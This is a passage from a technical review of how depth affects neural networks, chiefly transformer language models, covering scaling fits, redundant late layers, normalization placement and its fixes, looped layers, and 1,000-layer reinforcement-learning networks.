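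The uncertainty in the depth exponent is almost large enough to account for that result. If the width exponent is 0.98 and the depth exponent could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.8, the same minimization gives an optimal depth that grows at a rate between $N^{0.45}$ and $N^{0.21}$. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, argue for still slower growth, equivalent to about $N^{0.15}$. Their main comparison is weak evidence for this because the 64-layer model that did worse than a 32-layer one also had 7% fewer parameters.

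### Deep and narrow against shallow and wide

Very shallow language models do badly compared with deeper models of equal size. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) trained families of models with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. Within each family, they offset the parameters in extra layers by narrowing the MLPs and kept the width of the residual stream fixed. The best models had 5, 12 and 24 layers, and the one-layer models had losses 0.46, 0.62 and 0.69 nats higher, respectively. Most of the gain came from the first few added layers, and models became worse once their MLPs were narrower than the residual stream.

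The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two larger models, with 36 and 9 layers, each with 1.01 billion parameters outside the embeddings and the same amount of compute. The deeper model was consistently better. If both have MLPs of the usual proportions, their ratios of width to depth are about 42 and 340, so the inverse-depth formula also predicts that the 36-layer model will be clearly better. The report does not establish the depth at which adding layers stops helping.

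Petty and colleagues also tested whether depth helps models combine familiar parts in new ways. In one task, the models translated sentences into logical formulas. A test sentence might use "hedgehog" as an object when the training examples used it only as a subject. Deeper models generally did better, even when the researchers compared checkpoints with equal language-modelling loss, so the benefit did not come only from lower loss. But on three of the four tasks, the benefit levelled off after two to six layers, whatever the model's size. Even the deepest models failed systematically when a sentence had an unfamiliar structure, such as more deeply nested clauses than those in training.

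*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares 512-layer and 128-layer models, each with 3 billion parameters. When both used the usual pre-layer normalization, the deeper model did worse, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of training it. A 512-layer model built with KEEL, a design that makes very deep networks easier to train, did better than the standard 128-layer model on harder tests such as GSM8K and MMLU, even though the 128-layer model had the lower training loss. Because these two models also differ in design, depth may not account for the whole advantage.

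Extra layers may help greatly on a few tokens while barely changing the average loss. Suppose one token in a thousand requires a long chain of dependent steps, and extra layers raise the probability of the right answer on that token from 5% to nearly 100%. The loss on that token falls by 3 nats, but the average falls by only 0.003. By Liu and Gore's formula, going from 80 layers to 160 lowers the average by 0.019 through the depth term alone. The fitted curve would therefore look much the same whether or not the model could handle those tokens.

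Averaging and composition can also occur in the same model. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that layers form groups whose layers do similar work, with later groups using the results of earlier ones. They tested this on Pythia-12B with the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". When they added noise to the words "The Space Needle", the model no longer gave that answer. They then restored the original vectors one at a time. The model answered correctly again when they restored a vector at those words in one of many earlier layers, or the vector at "downtown" in one of many later layers.

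This suggests that an earlier group of layers retrieves facts about the Space Needle and a later group picks out the city, with each group's work spread over several layers. The evidence comes from one sentence in one model, but published tests on three other models found two similar groups, and the groups span more layers in deeper models. If added layers mostly enlarge existing groups, the loss can fall in inverse proportion to depth while the number of dependent steps stays the same.

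## Does depth that does little work mean wasted capacity?

A layer that does little work is wasted only if using the same budget differently would have produced a better model. Tests on a finished model cannot show this, because it requires comparing at least two training runs with equal budgets. Most studies of layer use examine models that somebody else has already trained.

### Three meanings of waste

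People who call depth wasted may mean that a network has far fewer linear regions than its size allows, that you can delete some of its layers with little loss in performance, or that another design would do better with the same resources. Counting regions tests the first claim and deleting layers tests the second, but neither tests the third.

A network that has fewer linear regions than it could loses nothing if the task doesn't need more. The maximum of many numbers, for example, has few regions, but computing it still benefits from depth.

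A model can be better for its depth even if many of its layers are redundant and look like waste. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained language models that differed only in their number of layers, with the learning rate tuned for each. They then replaced each layer in turn with the linear map that best imitated it, and counted the layer as effective if the loss rose by more than 10%. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

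| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Other layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 12 | 0 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 3 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 9 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 14 | 13.47 |

The 32-layer model was the best of the four, although 14 of its layers did little by this measure. The exact counts are uncertain, because the paper's text puts the effective share of the 12-layer model at 75%, not 100%. Going from 12 layers to 32 lowered the loss by only 0.018 nats, while Liu and Gore's formula predicts about 0.155. The comparison varied only depth, so it can't rule out that a wider model with 2.3 billion parameters would have done better.

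A layer that lowers the loss only slightly can still be the best use of its parameters. By Liu and Gore's formula, adding a layer to a model with 64 layers and a width of 4,096 lowers the loss by only 0.0007 nats. Using the same number of parameters to widen the model lowers it by the same amount, because this shape is already the best for its size.

A layer may also help during training and become unnecessary afterwards. Cutting 20 layers from an 80-layer model may produce a better 60-layer model than training one from scratch, because good weights may exist that direct training would not find, as with Ba and Caruana's shallow networks. To find out whether the 20 layers were wasted, we would have to train a 60-layer model from scratch with as much compute as the 80-layer model used.

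### The curse of depth

The leading explanation for weak late layers is pre-layer normalization. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, call this weakness the curse of depth and trace it to the growth of the residual stream. The normalization gives every layer an input of the same size, so at the start of training their outputs are also about the same size, while the stream keeps growing. If the outputs are independent and each has length 1, the squared length of the stream averages $L$ after $L$ layers. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses this calculation to show that the next layer would need an output of length about $\sqrt L$ to match the stream. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives the same linear growth in variance for a full transformer and also concludes that layers near the output have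 less effect.

A longer stream also makes each layer less sensitive to its input. Let $\sigma_l$ be the standard deviation of the stream's coordinates at layer $l$. Norm divides by $\sigma_l$, so if we treat attention and the MLP as one block, the derivative of the layer has the form

$$\frac{\partial h_{l+1}}{\partial h_l}=I+\frac{1}{\sigma_l}M_l,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $M_l$ depends on the layer's weights. As $\sigma_l$ grows, the second term shrinks and the layer comes closer to passing its input through unchanged. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SpanNorm*, note that the term shrinks as $1/\sqrt l$ if the variance grows linearly.

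Sun, Song and colleagues argue that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially. Multiplying the derivatives of all the layers, they obtain the bound

$$\Big\|\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_1}\Big\|\le\prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\Big(1+\frac{A}{\sigma_l}+\frac{B}{\sigma_l^2}\Big)$$

with constants $A$ and $B$. If the variance grows exponentially, the factors approach 1 so quickly that the product stays below a fixed number, however many layers there are. They infer that the late layers of a very deep model hardly transform anything.

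That conclusion depends on the exponential case, which is hard to reach. If every layer's output has norm at most $c$, the stream's norm is at most $\|h_0\|+cL$, so its variance grows at most quadratically with depth, and the bound then has no fixed limit. Exponential growth would require the layer outputs to grow exponentially with depth too.

Small changes can also add up. If the layers' outputs are independent and each has length 1, the 80th layer turns the residual stream by only about six degrees. But the stream has length $\sqrt{40}$ after 40 layers and $\sqrt{80}$ after 80, and the cosine of the angle between the two is $\sqrt{40/80}$. Layers 41 to 80 together therefore turn the stream by 45 degrees, and the second half of a model of any depth would turn it by the same angle. The growth of the stream can explain why removing one late layer does little harm, but not why removing all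 of them would do little harm.

Training can offset the growth by giving later layers larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay, which most models use, discourages this.

The best evidence that normalization matters comes from two 130-million-parameter models that Sun, Song and colleagues trained identically except for where they placed it. In the model with pre-layer normalization, deleting almost any single layer after the first hardly changed its score on easy science questions. The other model used post-layer normalization, which rescales the stream after each addition. Its early layers were dispensable, and its late layers mattered most. The placement of normalization seems to determine which layers are weak, but post-layer normalization did not make every layer useful.

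### Dividing by the square root of the layer number

Sun, Song and colleagues propose a fix called LayerNorm Scaling, in which layer $l$ takes $\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)/\sqrt l$ as input instead of $\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)$. The change adds no parameters, and it lowered perplexity at every model size they tried.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Standard perplexity | With scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 |
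| 250 million | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |

In a separate run with 7 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, scaling lowered the final loss from 2.69 to 2.50. In the 130-million-parameter model, it reduced the variance of the last layer's output from as much as 175 to about 25, and deleting a late layer did more damage than it did without scaling.

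The reason the fix works is less clear. Dividing layer $l$'s input by $\sqrt l$ also makes its output smaller. If the output is proportional to the input, layer $l$ adds a vector of squared length $1/l$, and after 80 layers the squared length of the stream is about 5 instead of 80. But the 80th layer's output is about 5% as long as the stream, compared with 11% without scaling. The fix therefore makes late layers weaker relative to the stream at the start of training, and any extra influence they gain must come from training.

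The gain is also probably too large to come from better use of depth alone. At 7 billion parameters it was 0.19 nats, while the whole depth term in Liu and Gore's formula is only 0.09 nats for a model with 32 layers. The 7-billion-parameter run used fewer than three tokens per parameter, so the fix may mainly have sped up the early part of training.

Other groups have had mixed results with the fix. Grigorev (2026), in *IMU-1*, found that it lowered training loss by 0.36% in an eight-layer model, which is too shallow to test the idea properly. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained much longer, with more than 200 tokens per parameter. The fix lowered the loss from 2.18 to 2.16 at 360 million parameters but raised it from 1.96 to 1.97 at 1.7 billion. By their measurements, the models with the fix relied less on their later layers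 than the standard ones.

However, Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, tuned the learning rate separately for each design and found that average accuracy on eight tests rose from 48.0% to 50.9% at 1.3 billion parameters and about 80 tokens per parameter. Longer training alone therefore does not remove the gain, and the disagreement with Kapl and colleagues remains unexplained.

### Training with 512 layers

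Srivastava and Kanan argue that a growing stream is not a defect. Norm includes a learned vector that multiplies each coordinate. In 16 language models from nine families, they found that this vector grows and changes direction steadily with depth. They interpret it as a code that marks which layer is reading the stream. Their design, LayerRoPE, makes the code explicit with one shared vector that each layer scales and rotates according to its position. LayerRoPE also rescales each layer's output.

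They tested several designs on narrow models with 48 to 512 layers.

| Design | What happened as layers were added |
|---|---|
| Post-layer normalization | Training failed from 192 layers |
| Normalizing each block's input and output | Loss rose beyond 96 layers |
| LayerNorm Scaling | Loss rose beyond 96 layers |
| Pre-layer normalization | Loss stopped falling after 256 layers and rose at 512 |
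| DeepNet, designed for very deep models | Loss fell at every depth |
| LayerRoPE | Loss fell almost throughout and was the lowest at every depth |

Tuning the learning rate for each design and depth did not change the overall pattern. The fix for the curse of depth broke down earlier than the standard design it was meant to improve. LayerRoPE made the stream's variance 4 to 100 times larger in the 1.3-billion-parameter models, while reducing each layer's input and amplifying its output. Late layers can evidently be useful even when the stream's variance is large.

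These runs show that adding layers can keep improving a model of fixed width up to 512 layers, but not that so many layers are a good use of parameters. The models had between 18 and 111 million parameters, which implies a width of about 128, so the deepest was four times as deep as it was wide. A model with 32 layers and a width of 512 has the same number of parameters in its layers, and by Liu and Gore's formula its loss would be far lower.

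Srivastava and Kanan estimate that, at ordinary shapes, LayerRoPE reaches the loss of a standard 1.3-billion-parameter model with 3.4 times less compute. Showing waste requires this kind of comparison between what two designs achieve with the compute they use. But LayerRoPE also tolerates much higher learning rates, so part of the saving may come from faster training rather than better use of the late layers.

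SpanNorm also beats the standard design on an equal budget. It normalizes the stream after every layer, and it keeps training stable by first adding back the layer's original input. In a model with 5 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, it lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 12.5 to 11.8 and raised average accuracy from 64.1% to 66.6%. Wang, Li and colleagues also trained a 128-layer version with 6.5 billion parameters. Makers of large models have adopted similar changes for stability. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a large dense model that normalizes each block's input and output, with output scales that start lower in deeper models.

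Some researchers report that extra layers make models worse. Fahim and Karim found that at a width of 512, a 24-layer model had a loss of 3.468, compared with 3.435 for a 16-layer one. Since a 24-layer model can compute whatever a 16-layer one can, the higher loss must come from training. Fahim and Karim suggest that the earliest layers receive too weak a gradient to learn, a problem that is nearly the reverse of the curse of depth. But they used a single random seed and the same learning rate for every combination of depth and width. Muhtar and colleagues tuned the learning rate and found that models improved with each increase in depth from 12 to 32 layers.

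Near the best balance of depth and width, extra layers neither waste capacity nor help much. *Falcon Perception* (2026) compares five shapes of a model for images and text, all with about 300 million parameters. The version with 42 layers and a width of 512 scored 54.0 on the paper's main measure, and the one with 20 layers and a width of 768 scored 53.2.

### Adding layers during training

Adding layers during training can also make a model use its late layers more. Kapl and colleagues started with a four-layer model and repeatedly inserted copies of four middle layers until it reached full depth. Training was 1.29 times as fast as usual because the model was shallow for part of the time.

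At 1.7 billion parameters, their own version of this method matched the standard model's loss of 1.96 and did better on reasoning, with accuracy of 18.6% versus 13.8% on math word problems and 47.3% versus 34.8% on a set of simple synthetic reasoning tasks. The grown models also made more use of their late layers. On a variable-tracking task, the standard model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer.

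This is good evidence that standard training does not get the most out of a given set of layers. It isn't evidence that the model had too many layers, since the grown and standard models ended with the same depth. The link between depth and reasoning is also weaker than it appears, since LayerNorm Scaling raised accuracy on the synthetic tasks to 44.4% in a model that used its late layers less.

The placement of normalization may matter more when a model is grown by adding layers during training. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs*, trained nine-layer models to imitate an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they trained all nine layers together, pre- and post-layer normalization gave nearly equal losses of 2.7603 and 2.7607. When they added the layers three at a time, post-layer normalization did better, with a loss of 2.7330 against 2.7658.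 In the pre-layer normalization model grown this way, the last three layers passed their input on almost unchanged.

Growing took about twice as much computation as training all the layers together. However, a model with post-layer normalization whose layers were trained together still did worse than the grown one when given the same amount of computation. The comparison used one random seed and a very shallow model, so it suggests that normalization and growth interact but doesn't show how strong the interaction would be at 80 layers.

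### Sparsity

Muhtar and colleagues link better use of depth to sparsity, by which they mean anything that reduces how many parts of a network interact. Their examples include weight decay, long texts that concentrate attention on a few tokens, attention heads that share some of their parameters, and mixture-of-experts layers, which run only some of their parameters for each token.

The argument uses a simplified network in which each layer receives only a share $\rho$ of the stream's variance. The bound on the variance then grows by a factor of $(1+\sqrt{\alpha\rho})^2$ per layer, where $\alpha$ measures how much the layer amplifies its input. Sparser layers make the stream grow more slowly. In experiments with real transformers, sparser models generally had lower variance and more effective layers.

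Combining several kinds of sparsity in a 32-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters raised average accuracy by 4.6 points over a plain 32-layer model. Each kind of sparsity also affects training in other ways, so better use of depth may not explain the whole gain. Csordás and colleagues expect weight decay to keep late layers weak by limiting their weights, while Muhtar and colleagues find that it makes layers more effective. Both effects could be real at different strengths of weight decay.

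### Running the same layers again

If late layers all do much the same work, a model might need only one set of layers, run several times. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, tested this at equal compute, with every model performing 20 layers of computation. The standard model had 20 different layers. The looped models had two separate layers at each end and, between them, a shared block that ran two, four or eight times.

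They fitted 116 training runs with the formula

$$L=E+\frac{A}{(N_{\text{once}}+r^{\varphi}N_{\text{rec}})^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N_{\text{once}}$ counts the parameters that run once, $N_{\text{rec}}$ those that run $r$ times, and $D$ the training tokens. With $\varphi=1$, running a block again would be as good as adding a new one. With $\varphi=0$, it would achieve nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Four runs of one block are thus worth about $4^{0.46}\approx1.9$ different blocks, at the computing cost of four.

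At equal compute, the looped models had higher losses, by 0.03 to 0.06 nats with two passes through the block, 0.05 to 0.08 with four and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight. Schwethelm and colleagues still found a gap of 0.061 nats with four passes when they used about 20 times as much compute as in their largest main runs. Repeating one block therefore cannot fully replace separate layers, even if many of those layers look alike. This is compatible with ensemble averaging, because copies of one layer are likely to repeat the same errors, so averaging cancels fewer of them.

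Whether looping is wasteful depends on whether memory or compute is scarce. A looped model with 410 million parameters that runs through its loop four times matches a standard model with 580 million, so it saves memory. But training it takes as much compute as training a standard model with a billion. Huginn and Ouro, two looped models with up to about 3 billion parameters, often match much larger standard models, but they also need extra computation to do so. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons at equal compute in which looped models were worse at recalling facts but equal or better at reasoning, so judging looped models by average loss alone may undervalue them.

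The design of the loop also affects $\varphi$. Computing gradients through only the last few runs lowered it to 0.38, and giving the model several parallel residual streams raised it to 0.65.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether the architecture or the training task keeps models from using more depth on harder problems. They trained standard transformers and MoEUT models, which reuse their layers, on generated math problems. Each model had 244 million parameters. Some were trained to predict both the question and the answer, and others only the answer. A question is mostly unpredictable, so a model that has to predict it may use many layers to estimate probabilities.

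The models trained only on answers used more of their layers to process the answer. MoEUT used many layers even when it was also trained to predict the questions. These were the results on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training:

| Model | Trained on questions and answers | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

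Both the architecture and the training task therefore affect how a model uses its depth. Using more layers did not guarantee a better result, since MoEUT did worse than the standard model when both had to predict questions. The measurements of layer use come from only four problems.

### Very deep networks in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, extra depth has sometimes improved performance far more than extra width. Networks for controlling simulated robots usually have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained much deeper ones with contrastive reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to recognize which future states belong to the same attempt as the present state and action.

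Robot arms controlled by networks of up to 64 layers spent two to five times as long near the goal as those controlled by four-layer networks. In some tasks with a humanoid robot, the deeper networks increased this time more than 50-fold. Improvement often came in jumps. The humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal with four layers, but walked there with 16. In one maze, performance continued to improve up to 1,024 layers, although the network that chooses actions had to stay at 512 because its training became unstable.

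Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues also compared depth with width, and found that a network with eight layers of 256 units beat one with four layers of 2,048 units in all three environments they tested. The wide network had about 35 million parameters, while even a 32-layer network of width 256 has only about 2 million. The extra layers were clearly not wasted, since the deeper network did better with far fewer parameters.

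Part of the benefit of depth came from collecting better training data. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues had one network explore while a deep and a shallow network learned only from the data it recorded. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the explorer was deep, but both did badly when the explorer was shallow. Depth therefore helped the robot gather useful experience as well as learn from it, and deleting layers from the finished network would not reveal how depth had helped with gathering.

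The result does not extend to reinforcement learning in general. With temporal-difference methods, which update each estimate of future reward using the next one, extra layers either didn't improve performance or made it worse. When training used a fixed set of recorded data, four layers often worked best.

Even layers that do useful work can be an inefficient way to improve a network. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) changes the same contrastive method so that it learns from sequences of three actions rather than single actions. In a hard maze, the original method needed 16 layers to do about as well as a two-layer network with this change. Deeper networks with action sequences did better still. *ANCRe* (2026) improves 16- and 64-layer networks for similar tasks by letting training decide which layers to connect directly, and concludes that standard residual networks underuse their depth.

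### Inefficiency, robustness or a good fit to the data

Csordás and colleagues find it wasteful that language models use half their layers to refine probabilities, because most practical tasks depend only on the few most likely tokens. They suggest that the width of the residual stream may be the bottleneck, since late layers that work independently need the stream to hold all their information at once. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* suggests that more efficient models may need architectures that encourage compositional use of depth.

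Weak layers may instead be the price of being able to train a deep model at all. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, examines how a residual network's output responds to its input by multiplying out the layers' derivatives:

$$(I+J_L)\cdots(I+J_1)=I+\sum_l J_l+\sum_{k<l}J_lJ_k+\cdots$$

Each term is a path that passes through some layers and skips the rest. Suppose the $J_l$ are independent and each is $r$ times as large as the identity. If we weight paths by their squared size, the average path passes through $Lr^2/(1+r^2)$ layers. In a 48-layer network, that is about 16 layers if $r=0.7$ and about half a layer if $r=0.1$.

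When $r$ is large, most paths are long and the layers can build on one another. But each layer on a path tends to lose some directions of variation, so the combined derivative keeps only a few, which makes the network hard to train. When $r$ is small, the directions survive but the layers act more like an ensemble. With post-layer normalization, $r$ stays constant with depth, while with pre-layer normalization it falls. Everett found that the number of surviving directions before training predicted which networks could learn to classify small photographs. The analysis covers networks of MLP blocks at the start of training, so it doesn't show how much this trade-off limits trained language models. The gains from LayerRoPE and SpanNorm suggest that the standard design's compromise can be improved.

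Redundancy could also make models robust, since a model whose layers overlap in function can tolerate errors in any one of them. This would help when engineers round the weights to save memory. But robustness does not require idle late layers. Kapl and colleagues found that swapping blocks of several layers hurt grown models less than standard ones, even though skipping late layers hurt the grown models more.

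Another possible explanation is that long chains of dependent steps seldom improve predictions on the training data. Most tokens in ordinary text may need only a few steps and a good estimate of probabilities, in which case averaging would be the best use of the remaining layers. The arithmetic experiments of Csordás and colleagues fit this explanation, because models used more depth when their training consisted of answers that required it. Csordás and colleagues point out that looping the layers to let a model "think" for longer might help if the architecture keeps models from using more depth on harder problems, but will not help if the training objective is responsible.

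One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train models of several shapes and designs with equal compute, tuning the learning rate for each. They would train one set on ordinary text and the other on the same text with a few percent replaced by problems that require a known number of dependent steps. They would then measure the loss on ordinary text, the accuracy for each number of steps, how strongly late layers depend on earlier ones, and how much rounding weights or skipping layers hurts performance.

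| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Inefficiency | Another shape or design has a lower loss on ordinary text for the same compute |
| Robustness | Among models with equal loss, those with more redundant layers suffer less from rounding and skipping |
| Good fit to the data | Adding multi-step problems makes late layers build on earlier ones, and no other design does better on ordinary text alone |
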